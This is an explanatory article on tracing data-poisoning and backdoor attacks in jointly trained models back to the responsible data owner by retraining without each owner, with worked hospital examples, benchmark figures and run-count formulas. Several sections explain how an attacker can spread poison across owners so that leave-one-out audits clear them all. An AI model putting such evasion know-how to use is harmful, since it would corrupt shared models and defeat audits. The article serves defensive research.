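# Tracing an attack to a data owner by leaving that owner out, and why retraining for every owner costs too much

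## Models trained on many owners' data, and the audit after an attack

Leave-one-owner-out attribution is a method for finding out whose data made a machine-learning model go wrong when several organisations trained it together. When the model makes a suspicious error, an auditor removes one organisation's data, retrains the model from scratch and checks whether the error is still there. The auditor then puts the data back and repeats the process for the next organisation. Because this means retraining the model once for every organisation, much of the research around the method is about getting the same answer with less computation.

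Suppose ten hospitals want a classifier that labels chest scans "tumour" or "clear". None has enough scans to train a good one alone, so they train one together. Each hospital is a data owner, a person or organisation that contributes a dataset to a shared model. Months later, a radiologist notices that the model labelled a scan with an obvious tumour as clear. This wrong output is the incident, the event that starts an audit. It may be an ordinary mistake of the kind every classifier makes, or one of the hospitals may have supplied data that somebody prepared to cause this error. If so, the other nine want to know which hospital it was.

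### What an auditor can see

The simplest way for hospitals to train a model together is to copy all their scans onto one machine. An auditor then has the scans, the labels and a record of which hospital sent each scan, and can remove one hospital's data and retrain. Privacy rules often restrict this in medicine and finance, and two other arrangements avoid pooling the data.

In federated learning the scans never leave the hospital. Training runs in rounds. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, break a round into three steps: a coordinating server sends out the current model, each hospital trains it a little further on its own scans, and the server combines what comes back. The usual way of combining is an average. Write $G_t$ for the shared model after round $t$, and $\Delta_{i,t}$ for the change that hospital $i$ made to the model's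 parameters (its update). Then

$$G_t = G_{t-1} + \sum_i w_i\,\Delta_{i,t}$$

where the weight $w_i$ is the hospital's share of that round's data. A hospital that exaggerates the size of its dataset therefore gains influence over the model. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a set of standard tests for federated attacks, give every owner the same weight for that reason.

An auditor here has only the hospitals' updates, not their scans. Each hospital sends one update per round, a long list of numbers, and the auditor can examine it only if the server kept it. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), a paper on tracing poisoned code suggestions, notes that tracing methods for federated learning typically assume the server kept these updates. Under secure aggregation, a cryptographic add-on, the server learns only the sum of the updates, so it has no individual ones to keep. *Unveiling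 the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys 14 federated platforms, seven of which support secure aggregation. Other systems have no server at all. Each owner swaps models with a few neighbours, so nobody holds a full record of who sent what.

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) hides even more. Each hospital splits every number in its dataset into random-looking pieces, called shares, and sends one to each of a few servers. To share the number 7 between two servers, a hospital picks a random number r and sends r to one and 7 − r to the other. The arithmetic wraps around, so neither share alone reveals anything about the 7. The servers can add two shared numbers by adding their shares, and longer protocols let them multiply. With these operations they can train a network on data that none of them can read. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama et al.,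 2024) describes an MPC system in which even the finished model and the record of its training exist only as shares. The auditor cannot open a scan or inspect an update, but the servers can run the audit as another computation on shares and reveal only its result.

### What the attacker does

Poisoning means putting data into the training set so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. The first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms, according to the US standards institute NIST (2025). NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's goal. Crude poisoning lowers accuracy on everything, and the hospitals would see the drop in their ordinary test results. An attacker who wants the model to misread one scan can use methods that are harder to notice.

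In a backdoor attack, the poisoned scans carry a chosen pattern, called the trigger (say, a small bright square in one corner), and the label "clear", so the finished model reads any scan with that square as clear. A single-target attack aims at one scan picked in advance, such as a particular patient's, and needs no trigger. A subpopulation attack makes the model err on a whole group, such as every patient over eighty. In clean-label poisoning, which can serve any of these aims, the attacker can alter scans but someone else assigns their labels.

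Rose and colleagues point to stealthy poisoning attacks that need control of less than 1% of the training set. In federated learning, a malicious hospital can also leave its data unchanged and alter the update it sends, for instance by multiplying it until it dominates the average. Some MPC protocols can prevent this by holding every participant to the agreed computation, but no protocol can verify that the scans a hospital entered were genuine.

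### Why defences during training leave work for an audit

It would be better to stop the poison before it reaches the model, and many papers propose ways to do so. Dou and colleagues divide the federated defences into those that try to identify and remove malicious owners and those that keep every owner but limit the effect of extreme updates. The median defence limits that effect by taking the median of the owners' values for each parameter instead of the average. Multi-Krum is a filter that measures the distances between updates and averages only those closest to their neighbours. In FLTrust, the server computes its own update from a small clean dataset and trusts owners' updates that point the same way.

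In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defences in 2,040 settings. Seven of the attacks poison data, and the table shows their average success rate, which is the share of poisoned test inputs on which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs, and MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
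|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 57.9% | 76.7% |
| Median | 54.5% | 42.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 8.6% | 32.5% |
| FLTrust | 46.3% | 18.8% |

Multi-Krum blocks the attacks almost completely on photographs, but on digits they still succeed a third of the time. FLTrust works better than Multi-Krum on digits but poorly on photographs. A consortium choosing a defence before training would have to guess which one would suit its data.

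The averages also hide the effect of differences between owners' data, which hospitals are sure to have because patients with different diseases go to different places. When Zhang and colleagues gave the owners different mixtures of digits, the attacks' success rate against Multi-Krum rose from 11.8% to 44.4% under one training algorithm and from 19.0% to 54.6% under the other. On photographs, the attacks' success rate stayed low, but under one of the algorithms the model's accuracy on ordinary images fell from 73.7% to 52.0%. They conclude that almost no robust defence exists for owners whose data differ.

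Dao and colleagues tested six methods for detecting malicious updates on CIFAR-10, with an attacker controlling 10% of the owners. Multi-Krum did well against a simple fixed trigger, cutting the attack's success rate from 58.2% to 12.2%. But IBA, an attack that tunes its trigger to the model, succeeded 100% of the time against all six methods. Multi-Krum failed even though the server knew how many malicious updates each round contained and removed about 82% of them. IBA's tuned trigger already fooled the model up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything, so part of its power comes from a weakness that the model has anyway. Retraining without the attacker's data would probably not fix that weakness, and an audit could not trace it to an owner because no owner caused it.

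The newest benchmark, *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026), tests 13 defences in a network of 20 owners with no server, where 15% of the owners are malicious. On CIFAR-10, the IBA attack succeeded at least 67.7% of the time against every defence. Traffic signs were easier to protect when the owners' data were similar, and Multi-Krum held IBA's success rate to 4.6%. When the data differed, the rate was 84.1%. Having a server helped in a test of a weaker attack on smartphone motion data. Three defences held the success rate to about 16–21% when a server ran the rounds, but with one of them the rate rose to nearly 100% when owners could compare only their neighbours' models.

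Chen and colleagues think that laboratory tests of this kind exaggerate the danger. Many tests assume that the attacker can take part whenever it wants, whereas a large federated system picks its participants at random. If each round uses 10% of the owners, a given owner has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking part in five chosen rounds in a row. When owners were picked at random, 1% to 10% of them were malicious, and their data and equipment differed realistically, several attacks became erratic or damaged the model's ordinary accuracy so badly that someone would notice. Others still worked well, especially on images and text. The criticism is fair for the setting they study, which is millions of phones. It applies much less to the ten hospitals, because all ten would normally take part in every round and a single malicious one already makes up 10%.

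Eleven of the 14 platforms in Chen and colleagues' survey list no defence against poisoning, so in practice there may be none to evaluate. The usual remedy, screening the data for oddities, does not carry over directly to MPC, because nobody may look at the data. Rose and colleagues grant that private input checks, or training many models on separate parts of the data, stop some attacks but not all. Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues had already argued in *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning* that, because of this weakness, MPC training needs audits after deployment to trace a fault to the responsible party.

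Better filters may not close the gap. NIST, which calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against", reports a theoretical result that a backdoor can't be distinguished from a naturally occurring feature of the data without assumptions about the attack. For example, if a hospital's scanner stamps a small mark in the corner of each image and most of its patients are healthy, a model trained on its honest data will learn to associate the mark with "clear", just as it would with a trigger. Filtering happens before anything has gone wrong, whereas an auditor can also use the incident itself as evidence.

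### What goes into the audit and what comes out

The incident consists of an input, the model's wrong output and the correct answer. Rose and colleagues, like earlier researchers on tracing, work from a single incident. The auditor also has the training record, which includes copies of the model saved at intervals, the settings of each training step, and perhaps the owners' updates or a compressed form of them. The original data may be unavailable. For example, a hospital may have left the consortium, or privacy law may have required it to delete its scans after training. An audit that depends on retraining needs those scans, while one that uses the training record requires someone to have decided before the incident what to save.

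The audit produces either a ranking or a list of accused hospitals. The ranking orders all ten hospitals by responsibility score and leaves the reader to judge who is responsible. The list includes only hospitals whose score passes some threshold, so it matters how often an innocent hospital will pass it. It must also be possible for the list to be empty, because the misread scan may be an ordinary error by an unpoisoned model. Someone could also report a doctored incident to frame a competitor. Rose and colleagues assume that nobody does, and refer to cryptographic commitments as a way to enforce this assumption.

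Most earlier work on tracing scored individual training examples, which is in some ways more informative. Rose and colleagues score whole owners for two reasons. First, responsibility lies with owners rather than with individual scans. Hospitals sign the agreements and answer to regulators, and the other nine can exclude a hospital from the next model. Second, scores for single examples can threaten privacy by enabling membership inference, which means working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If someone submits an acquaintance's scan as an incident and one training example gets an enormous score, they have probably learned that the acquaintance was a patient at the hospital that supplied the example. A single score per hospital reveals much less.

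The audit can establish which owner the harmful data came through, but not who put it there. An outsider may have broken into the hospital's systems and planted the poison, and Dou and colleagues count such compromised owners as malicious, along with fake owners that the attacker invents. Testing by owner also requires less retraining, since the direct test needs ten retrained models for the ten hospitals, while testing scan by scan would need one for every image in the training set.

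## What it means to leave one owner out

The leave-one-out test compares two models trained by the same procedure, one on all ten hospitals' scans and one on the scans of only nine. To turn the comparison into a number, the auditor chooses a function $f$ that takes a model and returns some measure of the incident, such as the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Write $D$ for all the data, $D_i$ for owner $i$'s dataset and $\theta(D)$ for the model that training on $D$ produces. The owner-level influence of owner $i$ is

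$$I_i = f(\theta(D \setminus D_i)) - f(\theta(D)).$$

If $f$ is higher when the error is worse, the culprit's influence should be strongly negative, because removing the culprit's data shrinks the error. A positive value means that the owner's data was reducing the error. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for any group of training examples and leaves the choice of $f$ to the user.

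### Choosing what to measure

Two natural choices are the probability of the wrong label and the loss on the incident. The loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Suppose the auditor retrains without hospital 4 and then without hospital 7, and the retrained models give these outputs for the tumour scan.

| Model | Probability of "tumour" | Probability of "clear" | Loss |
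|---|---|---|---|
| All ten hospitals | 0.02 | 0.98 | 3.91 |
| Without hospital 4 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| Without hospital 7 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Hospital 7 has about twice as much influence as hospital 4 on the loss (−3.40 against −1.61) and about seven times as much on the probability of "clear" (−0.58 against −0.08). Hospital 4 has no influence on the final label, because the model still answers "clear" without that hospital's data.

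Both measures rank the two hospitals in the same order here, but they can disagree when there is a third label. If removing a hospital moves probability from "clear" to "cyst", the probability of "clear" falls but the loss on "tumour" stays the same. An attacker usually wants one particular wrong answer, so the probability of that answer measures the attack more directly.

A third choice is the attack success rate, which averages over many inputs that carry the trigger, so the quirks of one scan matter less. But the auditor has to know the trigger, and usually knows only about the incident. If the misread scan has an odd white square in one corner, the auditor can paste the square onto a few hundred other tumour scans and see how many the model labels "clear". This doesn't work for a single-target attack, which has no trigger.

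Broader measures of influence can miss the attack. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an example's influence on the loss from its influence on the model's parameters, which statisticians call Cook's distance. A children's hospital might change the parameters more than any other owner because its scans look different, yet have nothing to do with the misread scan.

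The same problem appeared in an early defence that tested data by training with and without it. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes a dictionary attack on SpamBayes, a filter that learns from past mail which words indicate spam. The attacker sends spam containing a whole English dictionary, so the filter learns to associate ordinary words with spam and starts blocking legitimate mail.

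The "reject on negative impact" defence tests each message before the filter learns from it. It draws 20 training emails and 50 test emails at random, trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the suspect message, and compares their mistakes on the 50. It averages the results over five random draws. Every dictionary attack message reduced the number of correctly delivered emails by at least 6.8, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between those values caught every attack message and flagged nothing else.

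The defence failed against a second attack, in which a contractor sends a customer spam full of a rival's name so that the filter later blocks the rival's real bid. Nelson and colleagues could not separate these messages from ordinary spam, because their $f$ was the error on ordinary mail. The attack hardly changes that error, since it damages only one future email, which was not among the 50. An auditor who has the blocked bid can use it as the test email.

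### A model small enough to work by hand

Suppose the "model" is the mean of 30 numbers, and let $f$ be that mean. Owners A and B hold ten 0s each and owner C holds ten 3s, so the mean is 30/30 = 1. Without C, only 0s remain and the mean is 0, so C's influence is −1. Without A, the mean is 30/20 = 1.5, so A's influence is +0.5, and B's is the same.

Adding up the effects of removing each of C's examples separately understates C's influence. Removing a single 3 gives a mean of 27/29, or about 0.931, a change of −0.069. Doing this separately for each of the ten 3s gives a total of about −0.69 rather than −1, because the other nine 3s still raise the mean each time. If the auditor removes them in succession without putting any back, the effects grow from −0.069 for the first to −0.143 for the last and add up to −1.

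More generally, suppose an owner holds $k$ of the $N$ numbers, all equal to $v$, and the overall mean is $\mu$. Then

$$\text{exact removal} = \frac{k(\mu - v)}{N-k}, \qquad \text{sum of single removals} = \frac{k(\mu - v)}{N-1}.$$

The sum recovers a fraction $(N-k)/(N-1)$ of the true effect, so it understates the effect of the largest owners most. In a large dataset, it recovers about 99% of the effect for an owner with 1% of the data, but only about half for an owner with half of the data.

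Neural networks have the same problem in a less predictable form. If a hospital holds two nearly identical poisoned scans, removing either one may do little because the other remains, while removing both fixes the error. The standard influence function, a formula that estimates the effect of removing data without retraining, adds up the effects of single examples. Heo and colleagues point out that this additivity comes from the approximation and is not a property of retraining.

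The example also shows why influence isn't the same as guilt. Suppose $f$ is the squared error and the correct answer is 3. The full model's error is (1 − 3)² = 4. Without A it falls to 2.25, and without C it rises to 9. A and B now count as causes of the error, although their 0s may be honest measurements.

### How many training runs the test needs

The mean of 30 numbers comes out the same every time. A neural network does not, because training starts from random parameters and goes through the data in random order. Two runs on identical data give different models, and these differences are called seed noise. If the label changes when the auditor leaves out hospital 7, the cause may be the missing scans or just the new run. The definition therefore needs an average over runs:

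$$I_i = \mathbb{E}_s[f(\theta(D \setminus D_i, s))] - \mathbb{E}_s[f(\theta(D, s))],$$

where $s$ is the random seed. Research on deleting data from models uses the same idea. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, take the goal to be the whole distribution of models that retraining could produce, since no single retrained model is the right one.

A sensible first step is to retrain several times on all the data. If most of those models read the scan correctly, the incident was largely an accident of one training run, and little error remains that could be traced to any hospital's data.

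The number of runs depends on how large the effect is compared with the noise. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of $f$ between runs, roughly the same with and without the owner, and let $\delta$ be the size of the true effect. The auditor trains $R$ models each way and subtracts the averages. Each average has variance $\sigma^2/R$. The runs are independent, so the variances add, and the difference has standard error $\sigma\sqrt{2/R}$. For the effect to be at least $z$ standard errors, we need

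$$\delta \ge z\sigma\sqrt{2/R}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R \ge 2z^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

With $z = 3$, a fairly strict standard, this gives:

| Size of the effect | Runs needed per model |
|---|---|
| Five times the noise | 1 |
| Three times the noise | 2 |
| Equal to the noise | 18 |
| Half the noise | 72 |
| A tenth of the noise | 1,800 |

For ten hospitals and an effect equal to the noise, the total is 198 training runs, 18 on the full data and 18 without each hospital. Every comparison uses the full-data runs, so doing more of those can reduce the total. With 36 runs on the full data and 12 without each hospital, the same precision takes 156 runs.

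Eighteen runs per model is the minimum. With eighteen, the expected result is exactly three standard errors from zero, so an auditor who requires a result of at least three standard errors will miss a real effect about half the time. Detecting it 90% of the time takes about 37 runs per model.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured the seed noise when a single training image is left out. They trained small classifiers from ten random starting points, with and without each image, and used the last five saved copies from each run. They tested whether the average change in loss on a test image differed from zero. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if removal had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The p-value averaged 0.331 with 150 handwritten digits as training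 data and 0.692 with 500 photographs from CIFAR-10, so noise often hid any effect the image had.

Much of that noise came from the random starting parameters. When Nguyen and colleagues fixed these and varied only the order of the data, the average p-value fell to 0.025 for digits, but only to 0.487 for photographs. An auditor who has the original model's starting parameters could reuse them to reduce the noise, but the answer would hold only for that starting point. Bigger models may also not benefit from a fixed start, since a vision transformer on the same digits still had an average p-value of 0.786 with one.

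Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, writing that "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy." They removed single examples from a small dataset about concrete strength, retrained, and compared the results with the predictions of a method that avoids retraining. The effects of removal were real but tiny, so the correlation was close to zero for individual runs. It rose as they averaged over more seeds, approaching 90% with hundreds of them.

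The effect of leaving out a hospital's whole dataset should be easier to see than the effect of leaving out one image. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured noise against a much larger change in the data. They trained models on hundreds of random halves of a dataset, 20 to 40 times per half, and divided the variance between runs on the same half by the variance between halves. The median ratio was 3.43 for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained from scratch, but only 0.19 and 0.39 for two language models, which started from pretrained parameters and so had much less randomness at the start. For an effect as large as the typical difference between halves, the formula above gives 62 runs per model for the classifier, and 4 and 8 for the language models. Because the halves were random, these numbers are only a rough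 guide to the effect of leaving out one unusual owner.

Detecting a strong backdoor takes far fewer runs. Suppose models trained on all the data give the scan with the trigger a 0.95 probability of "clear", models trained without the attacker give it 0.05, and $\sigma$ is 0.05. The effect is 18 times the noise, and the formula gives less than one run. In practice the auditor would want two or three, since a single run can't show how large $\sigma$ is. Clearing an innocent hospital takes many more runs, because showing that an effect is close to zero requires precise averages. If several owners hold the same poison, removing one of them may change nothing, however many runs the auditor does.

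Averages can also hide how an effect varies between runs. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) compares two suspect training examples. Removing one always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing the other raises it by 1% but only one time in ten, so the average gain is the same. The paper therefore defines influence by how reliably someone could tell from a model's behaviour whether it had trained on the data. When the noise follows a bell curve, this depends only on $\delta/\sigma$, the ratio in the formula for the number of runs. At a ratio of 1, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the removal from a single run only 26% of the time. Measuring this influence directly takes hundreds of retrainings with and without the data.

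Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the choice between average and spread matters a good deal. They ranked random subsets of the data by how much removing each one changed the average output, and again by how much it changed the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 8% of their subsets on the concrete data and 11% on handwritten digits. An audit should usually start with the average, because the consortium wants to know whether a hospital's data made the error more likely. But the auditor should also look at the individual runs, because a poison that works in one run out of five produces two clusters of results, and the average falls between them.

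### Cases where the definition is hard to apply

Some data belongs to more than one owner. If a patient moves between hospitals, both may contribute the same scan, and removing one hospital's dataset leaves the other copy in training. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) study this problem for privacy in *It's My Data Too*, mainly using emails. In their illustration, four people exchange five emails, and Bob sent or received four of them. If Bob's data means every email he sent or received, leaving him out removes 80% of the training set. Under that definition, a poisoned email from Alice to Bob would implicate both of them.

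That broad rule makes sense for privacy, since an email can reveal secrets about anyone involved. To trace an attack, it is better to assign an email to its sender, who wrote the text. Scans can be harder to assign. If one hospital took the image and another labelled it, removing the scan removes both contributions, and only a record of who changed what can show which hospital was responsible.

The result of leaving an owner out is also harder to interpret when owners differ greatly in size. If one hospital supplied 60% of the scans, the model trained without it may do worse on everything, including the incident. The auditor can check for this by removing a random 60% of all the scans instead. If that changes the result on the incident just as much, the hospital's size is enough to explain the effect. If the auditor instead divided each hospital's influence by its number of scans, an attacker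 could lower its score by adding harmless data.

An owner's size also makes "the same procedure" ambiguous. Vary and colleagues trained on 25,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images for 24 passes, with 512 images per step, which takes about 1,170 steps. The same number of passes over the full set would take about 2,340. A model trained without a large owner's data may differ partly because it trained for fewer steps. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by keeping the removed image in the schedule and giving it zero weight in the loss. An auditor has to choose one of these methods and use it for every owner.

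The hardest case is an owner who holds all the examples of a class. Suppose only one hospital contributed scans labelled "cyst", and the model wrongly calls a tumour a cyst. A model retrained without that hospital's data has no examples of that label and will almost never predict it. The wrong answer disappears, and the hospital gets a very high influence score even if none of its scans were poisoned. Conversely, if the hospital were the only source of tumour scans, removing it would make the error worse, so it would look innocent even if it had also supplied the poisoned data.

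It helps to check what else changed when the hospital was left out, whereas changing $f$ from loss to probability doesn't help here. Removing a poisoner should fix the incident while leaving the model able to recognise ordinary cysts. If the model can no longer recognise any cysts, the test has mainly shown that the hospital was the only supplier of cyst examples, and the hospital's score is weak evidence of blame.

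### How this differs from owner-level differential privacy

Differential privacy also compares training with and without someone's data, but it sets a limit before training and does not measure anything after an incident. A training method has owner-level differential privacy if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one owner's data, and any set $E$ of possible models,

$$P[\theta(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[\theta(D') \in E] + \gamma.$$

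$\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the guarantee, and $\gamma$ is a small allowance for failure. Let $E$ be the set of models that label the radiologist's scan "clear". Suppose $\varepsilon = 1$, $\gamma$ is negligible, and training without a certain hospital's data has a 1% chance of producing such a model. With that hospital's data, the chance is at most about 2.7%. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the multiplier is nearly 3,000, so the guarantee rules nothing out in this case.

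The usual way to achieve this is to cap how far each owner's data can move the model in one step and then add random noise. The cap applies equally to honest and malicious owners, so it cannot identify a culprit. Panda and colleagues point out that it also has to hold for every possible pair of datasets, whereas influence concerns only the dataset the consortium used. Influence can also be positive or negative, so it can show that an owner's data was preventing the error.

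The phrase "differ only in one owner's data" can mean several things. Ganesh and colleagues compare three versions: changing one example, changing the content of every example that involves a person, and removing all of those examples. The third is closest to leaving an owner out, but they use the second because they consider it hard to design accurate training methods for the third.

A strong guarantee would make a leave-one-out audit less necessary, because no single owner could have had much effect on the incident. It would also make the model less accurate, and the loss is likely to be large for the ten hospitals. Each supplies about a tenth of the data, and noise strong enough to hide one hospital's share would also hide much of what the model needs to learn.

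## When several owners carry the same poison

If two hospitals hold the same poison, the error may persist when the auditor leaves out each one in turn, because the other hospital's poison is still in the training set. The auditor would then wrongly clear both hospitals, despite following the method correctly.

Several owners can have the same poison in their data without colluding. One attacker may have broken into two hospitals, or two honest hospitals may have bought labels from the same dishonest contractor. Rose and colleagues expect attackers to spread poison across datasets on purpose, because a little in each looks less suspicious than a lot in one.

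### A threshold example

Suppose hospitals A and B hold 150 poisoned scans each and the other eight hold none. Let $f$ be 1 if the trained model makes the error and 0 if it doesn't, and ignore seed noise. A hospital's score here is its owner-level influence with the sign reversed, so a culprit's score is positive. The scores depend on how many poisoned scans the attack needs.

| Data removed | Poisoned scans left | If 100 suffice | If the attack needs 200 |
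|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | Error | Error |
| A only | 150 | Error | No error |
| B only | 150 | Error | No error |
| A and B | 0 | No error | No error |
| **Score of A, and of B** | | **0** | **1** |

Removing the pair lowers $f$ by 1 in both cases. The two scores add up to 0 in one case and 2 in the other, so they do not reliably measure the joint effect of A and B.

An attacker who knows about the audit can aim for the scores of 0. If $m$ hospitals hold $p$ poisoned scans each and the attack needs $T$, leave-one-out clears all of them when

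$$(m-1)\,p \ge T, \qquad \text{that is, when the total } mp \ge T\,\frac{m}{m-1}.$$

The more data owners an attacker controls, the less extra poison it needs to hide. With two hospitals, the attacker needs twice the minimum amount of poison. With five it needs 25% more than the minimum, and with ten it needs 11% more.

The auditor can instead leave out pairs of hospitals, which means testing 45 pairs for ten hospitals. This catches A and B, but if 100 poisoned scans are enough for the attack and a third hospital holds 150, the attack survives even when A and B are both removed. If the attack needs 200 poisoned scans, removing A along with an innocent hospital also stops it, so the auditor has to look for groups in which every member must be removed to stop the attack.

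An uneven split can also hide an owner who holds poisoned data. If the attack needs 100 poisoned scans, and A holds 250 and B holds 50, leaving out A stops the attack but leaving out B doesn't, so A scores 1 and B scores 0. The consortium expels A and keeps B, whose 50 scans have no effect until someone adds another 50 poisoned ones.

Real attacks rarely start working at a single threshold. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, ran federated training with 100 owners and compared one attacker with four who all used the same trigger. The attack succeeded more often with four attackers in every run, by an average of 7.5 to 64.6 percentage points depending on the setting. When success grows gradually like this, leaving out one of the four might well lower the rate enough to notice. In another test, the success rate of a single attacker who contributed poison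 four times came within 6.1 points of the rate for four attackers who contributed once each. This supports the example's assumption that the amount of poison matters more than who holds it.

Lian and colleagues also tested attacks that give each of four owners a different piece of the trigger. None of the 60 models trained this way needed the whole trigger. At the median, the best single piece worked 86% as often as the full trigger. A model retrained without one of the four owners would therefore probably still respond to the other pieces. If the attack needed all four pieces, each owner would be easy to catch, because leaving any one of them out would disable it.

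### When removing one copy changes nothing

Rose and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, retraining without one of several guilty owners has no effect at all. Write $\mu_c$ for the distribution of clean data, $\mu_p$ for the distribution of poisoned data and $L(\theta;\mu)$ for the average loss of model $\theta$ on data from $\mu$. The training data is a mixture with a share $\alpha$ of clean data. Their Theorem A.2 rests on three premises:

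- Training finds a model with the lowest possible loss on the mixture.
- At least one model has the lowest possible loss on the clean data and, at the same time, the lowest possible loss on the poisoned data.
- The mixture contains some of each, so $0 < \alpha < 1$.

The conclusion is that the best models for the mixture are exactly those that are best on both parts, whatever the value of $\alpha$. The proof is short. The loss on the mixture is

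$$\alpha L(\theta;\mu_c) + (1-\alpha) L(\theta;\mu_p).$$

The model in the second premise minimizes both terms at once. Both weights are positive, so any model that does worse on either term has a higher total. The set of best models is therefore the same for every mixture.

To apply this to owners, suppose the eight honest hospitals hold identical clean datasets and A and B hold identical poisoned ones. The clean share is 8/10 with everyone and 8/9 without A. In general, if $a$ owners hold one dataset and $b$ hold the other, removing one of the $a$ copies changes that dataset's share from $a/(a+b)$ to $(a-1)/(a+b-1)$. The best models stay the same until the last copy is removed.

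The theorem is about the set of best models, and each training run may produce a different one. But every model in the set fits the poisoned data as well as any model can, so if the poison's labels are consistent, they all make the error the attacker wanted.

The second premise holds when the clean data never shows the trigger and the model is large enough. A model can then learn "if the bright square is there, answer 'clear'; otherwise look for a tumour", and the two rules never conflict. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, define "large enough" using memorisation capacity, which is roughly the number of extra, irrelevant sets of inputs that a type of model can memorise on top of the correct classifier. In their setting, a backdoor attack is possible exactly when the model has spare capacity for inputs with the trigger. The same spare capacity also helps the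 backdoor survive when the auditor leaves out only one of two guilty owners.

The premise fails when honest data contradicts the poison. Suppose the eight honest hospitals have 200 tumour scans with the same bright square, correctly labelled. If a model can't tell these scans from the 300 poisoned ones, its best estimate of the probability of "clear" is the poisoned share, 300/500 = 0.60. Without A's scans, the share falls to 150/350 = 0.43, and the predicted label changes back to "tumour". Removing B's scans instead has the same effect, so leave-one-out traces the attack to both A and B.

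Ordinary training also departs from the first premise, because it usually doesn't minimise the loss alone. Regularisation adds a penalty for large parameters, so the model learns a rule more firmly when more examples support it. In a small model of this effect, a tumour scan without the trigger has log-odds of −3 for "clear", a probability of about 0.05, and the trigger adds $w$ to the log-odds. With $n$ poisoned scans, training chooses $w$ to minimise

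$$n\ln(1+e^{3-w}) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Solving this numerically gives the probability of "clear" for a tumour scan with the trigger:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | A and B included (n = 300) | Without A (n = 150) | Without both (n = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

With a strong penalty, removing A has a visible effect, though far less than half the effect of removing both owners. If seed noise is 0.05, the formula for the number of runs gives 4 runs per model to detect A's effect. With the weaker penalty, the effect is so small that the formula gives about 130 runs per model. As the penalty approaches zero, the result approaches the theorem's.

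Early stopping, which ends training before the loss reaches its minimum, has a similar effect, because a model trained on the poison fewer times learns it less well. The theorem is least accurate when there is very little poison, because it implies that any share above zero has the same effect, so one poisoned scan would do as much as 300. In practice, attacks with small amounts of poison often fail, and the threshold example describes those cases better.

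### Retraining after removing only part of the poison

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much poison must be removed before an attack stops working. They poisoned 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with a simple trigger. They then removed between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images and retrained from scratch, to simulate a developer who had found only some of them. Removing less than 80% brought no improvement on test images with the trigger. Even with 70% removed, the remaining 150 images, 0.3% of the training data, were enough to restore the backdoor.

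Goel and colleagues removed poisoned images at random, without dividing them among owners, but their result also applies to owners. If five hospitals had each held 100 of the 500 images, removing any one hospital would have left 400. Leave-one-out would have cleared all five, and so would leaving out pairs or groups of three.

The result was very different when Goel and colleagues swapped the labels on half of the cat and dog images in a second experiment. Retraining helped steadily more as they removed more of the mislabelled images. We would expect this from the theorem's second premise, because the swapped labels contradict correctly labelled pictures of the same animals and no model can fit both well. Leave-one-out should therefore work better on shared mislabelling than on a shared backdoor. With a backdoor in PCam, a set of lymph node scans labelled for the presence of cancer, retraining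 again did poorly until Goel and colleagues had removed most of the poison.

Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, repeated the test on two image datasets with 0.2%, 1% or 2% of the data poisoned. They varied how much of the poison had been found, from a single image to all of it. Full retraining repaired 40.68% of the poison's effect on average. Their method, which weakens the parameters most tied to the known poison without retraining, repaired 93.72%. Researchers usually judge such shortcuts against full retraining, but here retraining did much worse because the new model learned the remaining poison again.

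For the ten hospitals, expelling a proven culprit may not fix the model. Suppose a police investigation exposes hospital A, and the consortium retrains without A's scans. If B's 150 scans are enough to create the backdoor, the new model will have it too. The consortium should test the new model on the original incident before using it. If the error is still there, either another hospital also has poisoned scans or the model makes this mistake even without poisoned data.

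### How little poison an owner needs

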